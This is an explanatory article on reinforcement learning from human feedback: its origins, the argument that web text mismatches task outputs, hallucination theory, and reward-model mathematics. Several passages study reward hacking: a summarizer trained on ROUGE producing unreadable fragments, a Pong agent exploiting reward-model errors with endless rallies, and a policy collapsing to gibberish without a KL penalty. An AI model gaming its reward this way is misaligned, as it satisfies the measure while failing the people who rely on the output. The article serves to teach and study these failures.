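# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as a general way to fit pretrained language models to tasks

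## Pretrained language models and the origins of preference training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a machine-learning model on people's judgments of its outputs. Paid workers, called labelers, compare two or more outputs for the same input and pick the best. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those picks. The first model then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Developers of chat assistants such as ChatGPT use RLHF to turn a model that continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions.

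Most text on the web is not a good answer to anyone's request, so a model that imitates it faithfully may still respond poorly when a user asks for a summary. This is the usual reason given for fitting pretrained language models to tasks with human feedback. In September 2019, Daniel Ziegler and seven colleagues at OpenAI used RLHF to fit GPT-2, a language model trained to imitate web text, to four writing tasks. Over the next few years, researchers extended the method to question answering, dialogue and general instructions.

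### What a language model does

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any stretch of text, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary that could come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token in position $t$. In pretraining, developers go through a very large collection of text, mostly from the web, and repeatedly adjust the numbers inside the network (its parameters) so that it gives slightly more probability to the token that came next. The next token is the only target, and nobody labels the passages as good or bad, or as true or false.

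To generate text, a user gives the model some opening text, called the prompt. The software randomly samples one token according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and repeats the process with the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favors likely tokens.

Suppose a tenant writes a four-paragraph Reddit post asking whether it is worth suing a landlord who kept the deposit over a carpet stain that was there before the tenant moved in. Reddit users often end long posts with "TL;DR:" ("too long; didn't read") and a one-line summary. If the prompt is the tenant's post followed by "TL;DR:", a model that predicts web text well should put much of its probability on something like a summary. This is called zero-shot use because the model has not been trained for the task and the prompt contains no worked examples.

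The GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), reported what was then a new finding, that a pretrained language model could perform some tasks without being trained on them. OpenAI had pretrained the model on millions of webpages. It scored 55 on CoQA, a reading-comprehension test that involves answering questions about a document. That matched or beat three of four baseline systems, without using the test's 127,000-odd training examples.

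The standard alternative to zero-shot use is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect posts and the summaries their authors wrote, then continue training the model on those pairs with the same next-token objective, so it learns to imitate the examples.

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, gave two reasons why imitation may fall short. The first, which they call exposure bias, is that the model always sees the correct earlier tokens during training but has to continue from its own in use, so errors accumulate. The second is that a text can be summarized well in many ways, but training by imitation rewards only the wording in the example.

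In reinforcement learning, an agent has no examples to copy. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behavior to increase that number. The policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model's probabilities for that token. For the deposit post, the policy writes a whole summary, which is then scored. If the score is above a baseline, the training algorithm makes the tokens in that summary more probable; if it is below, the algorithm makes them less probable. This training doesn't require anyone to write an example summary, but it does require a way to score the model's summaries.

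### Scores from word overlap

Before 2017 or so, scores for generated text nearly always came from counting words. *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) introduced a quick test for machine translation, because human evaluations could take months and had to be redone for each new system. BLEU measures what share of the short word sequences (n-grams) in a machine translation also occur in professional translations of the same text. A penalty for short output stops a system from scoring well with a few safe words.

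ROUGE is a similar metric for summaries. It counts how many n-grams of a human-written reference summary appear in the machine's summary. Researchers usually report a version that balances this against the share of the machine's n-grams that appear in the reference. ROUGE-1 uses single words, ROUGE-2 uses pairs, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order.

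This can go wrong on a single text. Suppose the tenant's own summary was "Landlord kept my deposit, can I sue?" The candidate "I kept my deposit, can landlord sue?" swaps the two parties but gets a perfect ROUGE-1 score of 100 because it contains the same seven words. "Landlord refuses to return deposit. Is suing worth it?" is accurate but scores 25. If the score counts matching word pairs instead, the wrong summary gets 50 and the accurate one gets zero.

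Summarization researchers also had trouble beating a simple baseline called lead-3, which copies the first three sentences of the input. On CNN/Daily Mail, a collection of about 287,000 training pairs of news articles and summaries, lead-3 scores 39.2 on ROUGE-1. Paulus and colleagues listed an earlier neural system that writes its own sentences at 35.46, and noted that another recent one had also scored below the lead-3 baseline in its own paper. Copying the opening works fairly well for news stories because they put the main facts first, but in the deposit post it would return whatever the tenant wrote first.

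If summaries are evaluated with ROUGE, the obvious approach is to use ROUGE as the reward in training. Paulus and colleagues did this with a recurrent neural network on CNN/Daily Mail. They trained one version on the reference summaries alone, one with reinforcement learning on ROUGE-L, and one on a weighted sum of the two objectives. For 100 test articles, five people then rated each summary from 1 to 10.

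| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reinforcement learning on ROUGE-L | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both objectives | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only with reinforcement learning had the best ROUGE score, but its summaries were by far the hardest to read. In one example, about the racing driver Jenson Button, its summary broke down into fragments and ended in stray periods around the words "In" and "And", yet it scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, against 41.58 and 44.00 for the two readable summaries. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (Chen and Bansal, 2018) left this model's scores out of its comparison with earlier work because the summaries were so hard to read.

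The trouble lay in the reward. The algorithm was not obviously to blame, since the same reinforcement learning gave the best summaries of the three when a term held the output near ordinary language. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) later measured the problem using human ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles, with five raters per summary. ROUGE ranks whole systems reliably when averaged over many articles, but reinforcement learning depends on scores for single summaries, and ROUGE barely works for comparing several summaries of one article. The rank correlation between ROUGE-1 and the human ratings was 0.29, and only 39% of the summaries that ROUGE-1 picked out as good were good according to the raters.

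### Rewards learned from people

Research on games and robots produced a different answer to the problem of the missing score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents on tasks where a person can recognize good behavior but can't demonstrate it or write a formula for it. The agents needed up to thousands of hours of experience, too much for a person to score every action, so the researchers trained a network to score actions in the person's place.

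Their system ran three processes in parallel. The agent acted and trained on the predicted reward. The software showed a person pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's recent behavior, and the person said which was better. The reward network trained on all the comparisons so far. They asked for comparisons because people were much more consistent when comparing clips than when giving absolute scores.

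On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with access to the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. With human feedback, the agent never got past the first level of Qbert, but on the driving game Enduro it beat the same algorithm trained on the game's own score, apparently because people rewarded partial progress. The best-remembered result is a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips, a task for which no one had a reward function, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of human time.

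"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also reported a failure that mattered later. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training (offline collection), the reward network was accurate only for early behavior, and the agent exploited its errors on later behavior. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever scoring, which produced endless rallies. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep judging behavior as the policy changes (online collection).

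Researchers had already tried training language systems on human reactions, with uneven results. One e-commerce translation system was trained on 148,000 user ratings of about 70,000 translated product titles, given on a five-star scale. The outcome was disappointing, and the team suspected that the ratings were unreliable. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) followed up on this suspicion by studying how to collect judgments of translations most reliably and how well a model can learn to estimate them. "Bandit feedback" means that the person judges the one output shown and never supplies the right answer.

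The Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which keeps the language intact, came from research on models that generate sequences of any kind, including text. *Sequence Tutor* (2016), by Jaques, Gu and colleagues, started from a sequence model trained in the ordinary way to predict the next step, then maximized a reward minus a penalty for moving away from that model. The penalty is the KL divergence between the new model's probabilities and the original's. Paulus and colleagues' mixed objective served the same purpose but needed reference summaries, whereas a KL penalty needs only a copy of the original model.

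Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, then applied the KL penalty to chatbots. They had 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 dialogue models, and computed rewards from signs that users were enjoying themselves: positive sentiment, longer conversations, and the number of times the user typed "ha". They also rewarded the bot for asking questions. Without the penalty, the bot asked a question at every turn and always used all 30 tokens it was allowed, in phrases such as "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, it wrote plausible sentences and became noticeably more cheerful and polite.

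Ninety crowd workers rated the quality of the KL versions at 2.33 to 2.60 out of 7, which is low but above the 1.87 for a comparable bot without the penalty. Compared with the original model before any reinforcement learning, the new bots drew more positive reactions but no better quality ratings. Jaques and colleagues attributed this to their rewards, which did not fully capture what makes a conversation good. The penalty could therefore keep a policy's language from breaking down while it was trained on a flawed reward, but it did not fix the reward.

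Böhm and colleagues, whose paper came out in the same month as the OpenAI work, did try to repair it for news summaries. They trained a reward network on the human ratings described above, partly by converting the ratings into pairwise preferences, which worked better than predicting the ratings directly. The network's rank correlation with human judgment was about 0.5, and it needed no reference summary. They then replaced ROUGE with this network in an existing reinforcement-learning summarizer. ROUGE-1 fell from 40.9 to 39.2, while the average human rating rose from 1.75 to 2.20 on a three-point scale. Raters scored the new summary higher for 75% of the documents and the old one higher for 15%. The test covered only 20 documents and three raters, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the direction of the changes is the reverse of the Paulus result.

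### The step taken in September 2019

Ziegler and colleagues combined the two lines of research. Three of the eight researchers, Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, had worked on the Atari and robotics experiments, and the group took the KL penalty from Jaques and colleagues. They published their paper in September 2019 and revised it in January 2020, so later works cite the same experiments under either year.

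Ziegler and colleagues added a large pretrained model to both parts of the method, starting the policy and the reward model from the same 774-million-parameter GPT-2. Christiano and colleagues had started from agents that acted at random. Jaques and colleagues had used a pretrained dialogue model as the policy but had written the reward formulas by hand. Böhm and colleagues had encoded texts for their reward network with BERT, a pretrained model that they left unchanged, and had used the network to train summarizers of an older design. Because of pretraining, Ziegler and colleagues' policy could write fluent English before any reward training, and their reward model did not have to learn what a sentence is from a few thousand comparisons.

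Their tasks all had the same form as the deposit example. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes each task as deciding what text should follow a starting text, which for summaries is the article or post plus "TL;DR:". Labelers picked the best of four continuations. Two of the tasks were to continue a book passage in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and 5,000 comparisons were enough for good results. The other two were to summarize Reddit posts and news articles, and models trained with 60,000 comparisons mostly copied sentences from the input.

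OpenAI's stated motive was to handle language tasks that have too little or no example data, and for which any reward a programmer can write is a poor proxy for what people want. It added that reinforcement learning can correct mistakes that supervised learning would not catch, but that programmatic rewards "can be detrimental to model quality", a phrase that comes almost word for word from Paulus and colleagues. For safety reasons, the team also hoped that a learned reward could represent requirements such as "don't lie", which no word-overlap score can express, and wanted to test safety techniques on machines that talk to people, after earlier work on games and simulated robots.

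## The argument that web text does not match task outputs

OpenAI's motives in 2019 were scarce example data and poor automatic scores, and both would apply to a model pretrained on any text. The usual argument for RLHF starts from the pretraining text itself. It has three premises:

1. Pretraining moves a language model's probabilities toward the frequencies with which text occurs on the web.
2. On the web, the text that follows a request is often not a good response to it.
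3. A user who types a request receives a sample from the model's probabilities for what comes next.

Therefore, a model that predicts the web faithfully will, by default, respond badly to many requests. This is the mismatch claim. The first premise is close to a theorem and the third describes how the software works, so the second premise and the words "by default" are most open to dispute.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) did not base their case on this claim. They described GPT-2's zero-shot performance as reasonable, and in the two style tasks they even relied on the starting model. Labelers judged only the style of a continuation, and the team relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

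### Who made which version

A year later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) criticized training by imitation, specifically SFT on human-written text. It gave three reasons why making such text more probable is a poor substitute for making outputs better.

One problem is that the training objective doesn't distinguish important errors, such as inventing a fact, from unimportant ones, such as picking a different synonym. Suppose the tenant's reference summary begins "Landlord kept my deposit", and a model gives the word "kept" a probability of one half. The loss at that word is −log 0.5, or about 0.69, whether the other half goes to "withheld", which would make an equally good summary, or to "returned", which would make a false one.

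Stiennon and colleagues also pointed out that the model has to assign probability to every human example, including the low-quality ones, so a vague summary by a hurried Reddit user counts as much as a careful one. Their last reason was that quality can drop when the model continues its own text, a problem Paulus and colleagues called exposure bias. Developers can often improve the output by favoring likely text when sampling, but this can lead to repetition.

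None of this is specific to the web. It carries over to pretraining because pretraining uses the same objective on different examples.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) argued that predicting the next token on a webpage is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, and they called the language-modeling objective "misaligned" for that reason. They said this difference causes made-up facts, toxic text and failure to do what the user asked. Their experiments tested RLHF as a fix for these problems, which is weaker evidence for their explanation than a direct test would be, because RLHF might help for some other reason.

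OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced the resulting models, called InstructGPT, and gave the same explanation. One sample that OpenAI published became the standard illustration. The prompt asked GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 continued with four similar requests, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. This is a sensible prediction, because a page that contains one such instruction may well be a list of them. Fortune (2022) used the same example on the day of the announcement. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, called next-word prediction "very different" from doing the user's task. The example is a single sample that OpenAI chose, so it explains the idea but does not show how often the problem occurs.

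*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) attributes the mismatch to falsehoods, offensive comments, private details about people, and low-quality or buggy code in web text. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), adds that the web over-represents certain viewpoints, partly because some groups participate online more than others. This imbalance could exist even if every page were unobjectionable. Private details, such as phone numbers, can also be unsuitable for a model to output even when they are correct.

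These versions describe different gaps between web text and task outputs. In a mismatch of form, the text that follows a request is not a response, as in the moon-landing sample. In a mismatch of content, it is a response, but a false, insulting or badly written one. In a mismatch of objective, training measures success by likelihood, which is not the same as quality.

These mismatches can occur separately. An accurate exam paper has only the mismatch of form, because each question is followed by another question. A forum reply that repeats a myth has the right form but the wrong content. Training only on requests and good responses would leave the mismatch of objective, because the loss would still treat "withheld" and "returned" alike.

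Mismatches of form and content are reasons to change the model's outputs, and SFT on good responses is an obvious way to do that. Korbak cites work in which SFT on about 1,000 examples gave gains competitive with RLHF. Only the mismatch of objective is a reason to prefer a learned reward over more and better examples.

### What the likelihood objective rewards

Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to raise the average log-probability that the model gives to web text:

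$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{web}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{web}}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log \pi_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big]$$

Here $p_{\text{web}}$ is the distribution of web text and $\pi_\theta(x)$ is the model's probability for the text $x$. This is the likelihood objective, and a standard identity splits it into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-H(p_{\text{web}})-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{web}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

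The first part, $H$, is the entropy of web text, which measures how unpredictable the text is and does not depend on the model's parameters. The second is a KL divergence, the same measure of difference that the KL penalty uses. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The first premise is nearly a theorem because the best possible model under this objective reproduces the web's probabilities exactly, although real models only approximate them.

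The formula has no term for truth or usefulness. Korbak concludes that the objective is misaligned with human preferences whenever the training text is not guaranteed to be desired behavior. One bad page in a billion would meet that condition, so the argument establishes that the objective and human preferences differ but not by how much, which has to be measured.

Suppose someone types "Why is it warmer in summer?" and, to use invented numbers, 20% of the web texts that follow this question are correct answers, which mention the tilt of the Earth's axis. Another 30% repeat the common error that the Earth is closer to the sun in summer. The other 50% are something else, such as the next question on a quiz sheet or a forum user's advice to look it up. The table compares a perfect predictor of this web text with a model that usually answers correctly.

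| What follows the question | Perfect predictor | Good answerer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 20% | 90% |
| Common error | 30% | 5% |
| Something else | 50% | 5% |
| Average loss on the web | 1.03 | 2.42 |

The average loss is the negative of the likelihood objective, treating each kind of continuation as a single outcome, so lower is better. The good answerer's loss is more than twice the perfect predictor's. Further pretraining on this web would pull the good answerer back toward answering correctly 20% of the time. Sampling that favors likely text would not help the perfect predictor answer correctly, because the common error is more likely than the correct answer.

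Now suppose the user puts the question inside text that looks like an encyclopedia entry, and the share of correct answers rises to 60%. This is consistent with the earlier figure of 20%. For example, if one in five pages containing the question resembles an encyclopedia entry, and a correct answer follows 60% of the time on those pages and 10% of the time on the rest, the average is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2. The model's probabilities originally covered every kind of page on which the question might appear, and the extra text limits them mainly to one kind.

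The parameters are the same in both cases, so the 20% measures how the model responds to a bare question, not what it is able to do. Properly stated, the mismatch claim is about this default behavior and does not imply that base models lack the ability.

Ouyang and colleagues, who made the claim about GPT-3, said much the same. They found that GPT-3 could answer questions about code but needed more careful prompting and did not usually follow instructions in that domain. OpenAI described RLHF as a way to "unlock" capabilities that GPT-3 already had, reasoning that the extra training could teach the model little that was new because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. That inference is plausible, though a small amount of training can sometimes teach a specific skill.

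### Task outputs on the web

One objection to the second premise is that the web already contains many task outputs. Reddit users summarize their own posts, and the dataset that Stiennon and colleagues used began as about 3 million such posts. Other people publish translations, worked solutions and answers to frequently asked questions. A model that predicts web text well has to learn to produce this kind of text too, which is why prompting it with "TL;DR:" can produce a summary.

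This objection answers the claim that a base model cannot produce outputs in the right form. If that form exists on the web and some piece of text reliably comes before it, a user can get it by typing that text. The model may still not produce the right form by default, because users write requests in their own words and do not usually disguise them as webpages. They would have to search for a prompt that works. Korbak describes prompting a base model as finding a sequence of tokens after which the desired behavior is likely under the pretraining distribution. He adds that there are no clear shortcuts to finding prompts that guarantee safe behavior, because there are so many possible prompts.

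Prompting only partly fixes the mismatch of content, because a prompt can only select text by visible features, such as its style or apparent source. In the example above, 40% of the continuations in an encyclopedia style were still not correct answers, and a prompt cannot remove those unless they look different from the correct ones. Reddit summaries have the same problem, since "TL;DR:" comes before good and bad ones alike. Stiennon and colleagues filtered roughly 3 million posts down to 123,169, partly for quality. Much of the filtering was for topic and length, however, so the number of posts removed is not an estimate of how many summaries were bad.

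The context can also lead a model to produce the wrong kind of text. Korbak and colleagues note that a model prompted with low-quality code is likely to continue with more low-quality code, even when the user wants good code. If a programmer asks for help with a buggy file, a model that predicts text faithfully is likely to add more bugs, because the existing ones are evidence that the rest of the file is buggy too.

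Prompting does not remove the mismatch between the training objective and the task, because it happens after training. It does make the mismatch matter less in practice for tasks where a good prompt is easy to find.

### Errors from error-free text

A more fundamental challenge comes from machine learning theory. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that pretraining leads to errors even when the training text contains none. It argues that cleaning falsehoods from the web would therefore not solve the problem of hallucination, the usual term for plausible false statements by a language model.

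The proof compares writing with judging. Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible texts into a set of valid ones, $V$, and a set of errors, $E$. They then turn the language model into a judge. The judge receives a mixture of texts, half of them valid texts drawn from the training distribution and half of them random errors, and it accepts a text as valid if the model's probability for it is above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. If $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the share of texts that it misjudges, then the share of errors in the model's own writing obeys

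$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{judge}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

So a model whose probabilities do not separate valid statements from errors will also write errors. The two terms at the end are usually small. For a person's birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the correct date and "I don't know", so $|V|/|E|$ is about 0.005. The other term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts the judge accepts and the total the training text gives to them.

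The likelihood objective tends to keep $\delta$ small. If the model gave the accepted texts too much or too little total probability, scaling those probabilities down or up would lower the loss, and training would eventually make that change. Calibration here means agreement with the training text, so the perfect predictor of the summer question is perfectly calibrated even though it repeats the common error 30% of the time.

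Birthdays are a good test case because they follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one that it has not seen. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already shown that a calibrated model should hallucinate such facts at a rate close to the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. Their reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items that appear only once in a sample to estimate how often the next item will be new. When the next item is a person whose birthday the model has never seen, a model that states dates as often as its training text does will state a date, and it will almost always be wrong.

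Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that respond to prompts and can output "I don't know". Their rule of thumb is that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training text, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The exact bound is lower by a correction that shrinks as the number of training examples grows. With perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18% for 100 million examples and below 8% for one million, so the rule of thumb is close only for large training sets.

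According to *Innovation* (2026), the earlier result by Kalai and Vempala requires that the model be calibrated and that the facts missing from the training text carry more probability than an error term. Without an extra assumption about how probable individual facts are, that error term grows with the size of the collection, and past a certain size the bound guarantees nothing. The theory therefore covers facts that are both arbitrary and rare. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) contrast such one-off details with recurring regularities such as grammar, for which errors are avoidable.

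This result shows that bad web text is only one cause of false output, but it does not refute the mismatch of content. Kalai and colleagues say that models reproduce errors from their training text, and that real, error-filled collections should push error rates above their bound. The proof also doesn't cover the mismatch of form. They assume that the training text consists of valid responses to the kind of prompts users will type. They call this assumption unrealistic and expect more errors where it fails.

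The proof gives stronger support to the mismatch of objective, because errors remain even when content and form are assumed to be perfect. Part of the cause is missing information, which no objective can supply. But a model could avoid these errors by outputting "I don't know" whenever it lacks a fact. That model would be a very poor predictor of text in which people state birthdays, since people who write down a birthday usually know it. A calibrated model states birthdays as often as they do, even when it doesn't know them, and the likelihood objective rewards it for doing so.

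This changes the mismatch claim slightly. The original argument is that a faithful predictor fails because the web is a poor guide. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that with error-free text, a perfect predictor would make no errors, but it would need a prohibitive amount of training data. Their result concerns the imperfect predictors that developers can build.

Some errors have little to do with any of the mismatches. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and over ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps, counted correctly by spelling the word. They attribute the difference mainly to the quality of the model, partly because models process tokens such as "EEP" rather than single letters. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) makes a related criticism of the whole approach, that better calibration and permission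 to abstain can help but do not correct a model whose internal picture of the world is wrong.

Kalai and Vempala concluded that a model that predicts well enough may need further training for that very reason. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, adds that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. A trivial example is a program that answers from a fixed list, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. To make a language model abstain, developers have to give up some agreement with the training text, and a reward, as used in RLHF, is one way to do this.

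Whether a model learns to abstain when it is unsure depends on how the reward scores wrong answers and abstentions. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Under such scoring a guess never does worse than abstaining and sometimes does better, so developers who train for high scores train their models to guess. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and giving one point for a correct answer, zero for abstaining, and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 0.9 the penalty is nine points. A model that is 80% sure then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 from answering, so it should abstain. A reward learned from people could also encourage abstaining if labelers prefer an honest "I don't know" to a confident wrong answer and can tell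 that the answer is wrong.

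## How a reward is learned from comparisons and optimized

The reward model has to score millions of outputs during training, although labelers can judge only some tens of thousands. Ziegler and colleagues describe the method in this notation:

- $x$ is the input, such as the tenant's post followed by "TL;DR:".
- $y$ is an output, such as a summary of that post.
- $\rho(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model writes $y$ after $x$.
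- $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the same probability for the policy, which begins as a copy of $\rho$. Reinforcement learning changes $\pi$ and leaves $\rho$ alone.
- $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score.

The starting model can be a raw base model or one that has already gone through SFT. For the style tasks, $\rho$ was GPT-2 fine-tuned on books, and Stiennon and colleagues started with a model fine-tuned on Reddit summaries.

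### Turning choices into scores

The reward model also starts as a copy of $\rho$. Ziegler and colleagues add a randomly initialized layer on top that turns the network's final internal representation of the text into a single number.

For each input, a labeler sees four outputs, $y_0$ to $y_3$, and picks the best. Ziegler and colleagues chose four because reading the post takes time, and a labeler who has read it can judge extra outputs cheaply. If $b$ is the number of the chosen output, the reward model's four scores give this probability for the choice:

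$$P(b)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3}e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of the negative logarithm:

$$\text{loss}(r)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(b)\big]$$

The loss in Ziegler and colleagues' paper lacks a minus sign. This is presumably a misprint, because minimizing the loss as printed would make the labelers' choices as unlikely as possible. Wu, Inan and colleagues include the sign when they restate the method for two outputs in *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

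Suppose the reward model scores four summaries of the deposit post 2, 1, 0 and 0. Raising $e$ to these powers gives 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1, so the model predicts that a labeler will pick the first summary 61% of the time, the second 22%, and each of the others 8%. The loss is −log 0.61, or 0.49, if the labeler picks the first summary, and 2.49 if the labeler picks the third.

Stiennon and colleagues showed labelers two summaries at a time. With two options the formula depends only on the gap between the scores, and the loss becomes

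$$\text{loss}(r)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})-r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)\big],\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$, called the sigmoid, converts any gap into a probability between 0 and 1:

| Score gap | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the labeler picks the higher-scored output | 50% | 62% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

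A comparison changes the reward model more when the model gave the labeler's choice a lower probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap between the two responses' rewards is equal in size to the probability the model gave to the response the labeler rejected. At a gap of 2, the size is 0.12 if the labeler agrees with the model and 0.88, in the opposite direction, if the labeler disagrees.

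Because the predictions depend only on differences between scores, adding 100 to every score for the same post would not change them. The comparisons therefore don't determine a zero point, and researchers have to choose one. Ziegler and colleagues shifted and rescaled the scores so that outputs from $\rho$ had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Stiennon and colleagues shifted theirs so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. Rescaling changes the differences between scores, so the table applies to the raw scores and not directly to the rescaled ones.

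### What the choice model assumes

The two-way formula is the Bradley–Terry model from 1952. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives it in an older form, where items $i$ and $j$ have positive strengths $p_i$ and $p_j$, and $i$ beats $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. For example, a summary of strength 3 would beat one of strength 1 in three out of four comparisons. Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$ turns this probability into the sigmoid of the score difference $r_i - r_j$. The four-way formula is the Luce–Shepard choice rule, which covers any number of options. Christiano and colleagues described their model of choices between video clips as a special case of this rule.

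*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the Bradley–Terry model and notes that real preferences often violate them:

- Preferences are transitive, so if people prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C.
- A single number captures everything that matters about an output.
- The probability of a choice depends only on the difference between two scores.
- Comparisons are independent of each other, and it makes no difference which labeler made them.

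A reward model that assigns each response a single score cannot distinguish disagreement among labelers from indifference. If half the labelers care mostly about accuracy and half about brevity, an accurate, long summary and a vague, short one would each win half the comparisons between them, so the reward model would learn equal scores for them. It would learn the same scores if every labeler were indifferent between the two.

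The four-way rule also mispredicts choices when some outputs are near-duplicates. Suppose a third summary joins the same two and copies the accurate one with a single synonym changed. If all three have equal scores, the rule predicts that each will win a third of the time. But the labelers who like brevity would still choose the short summary, so it would win half the time and the two accurate ones would split the rest. To fit those choices, the reward model would have to score the short summary about 0.69 higher than each of the others, although labelers like it no better. This could matter because all four outputs may come from one model and can be very similar.

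Another weakness is that the formula's predicted chance of a labeling mistake approaches zero as the gap between the two scores grows, but a tired labeler can click the wrong button on even the easiest comparison. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. With two options, this keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%, so a single careless answer cannot produce an enormous loss. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) takes a more general approach, treating each output's score as uncertain and deriving Bradley–Terry as a special case under particular assumptions about that uncertainty.

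Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, tested how well real reward models fit the sigmoid curve. They reproduced Stiennon and colleagues' summarization pipeline with openly available models of 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters. On held-out comparisons, their reward models gave the higher score to the labeler's choice 63% to 69% of the time, and larger models did better. The models agreed with labelers more often when the score gap was larger, but not at the rates the curve predicts. Huang and colleagues suspect that the test was unusually hard, because the held-out summaries came from 241 pairings of sources and the training summaries from only 47.

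### The KL penalty

A policy trained to maximize $r$ alone would do best by giving all its probability to the highest-scoring output. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this distribution collapse and points out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. If the reward is flawed, the policy also concentrates on outputs that score highly because of the flaws.

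In a test that needed no labelers, Ziegler and colleagues used a classifier trained on Amazon reviews as the reward, so continuations scored well if they resembled positive reviews. Without any penalty, the policy's two published continuations of the same story were the same gibberish, beginning "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The reviews used to train the classifier presumably contained no such text, so it had not learned to give that text a low score.

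The KL penalty prevents this by charging the policy for moving away from $\rho$. For a given input, the KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The software estimates the KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \rho)$ by sampling outputs from the policy $\pi$ and averaging the logarithm of the ratio of each output's probability under $\pi$ to its probability under $\rho$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

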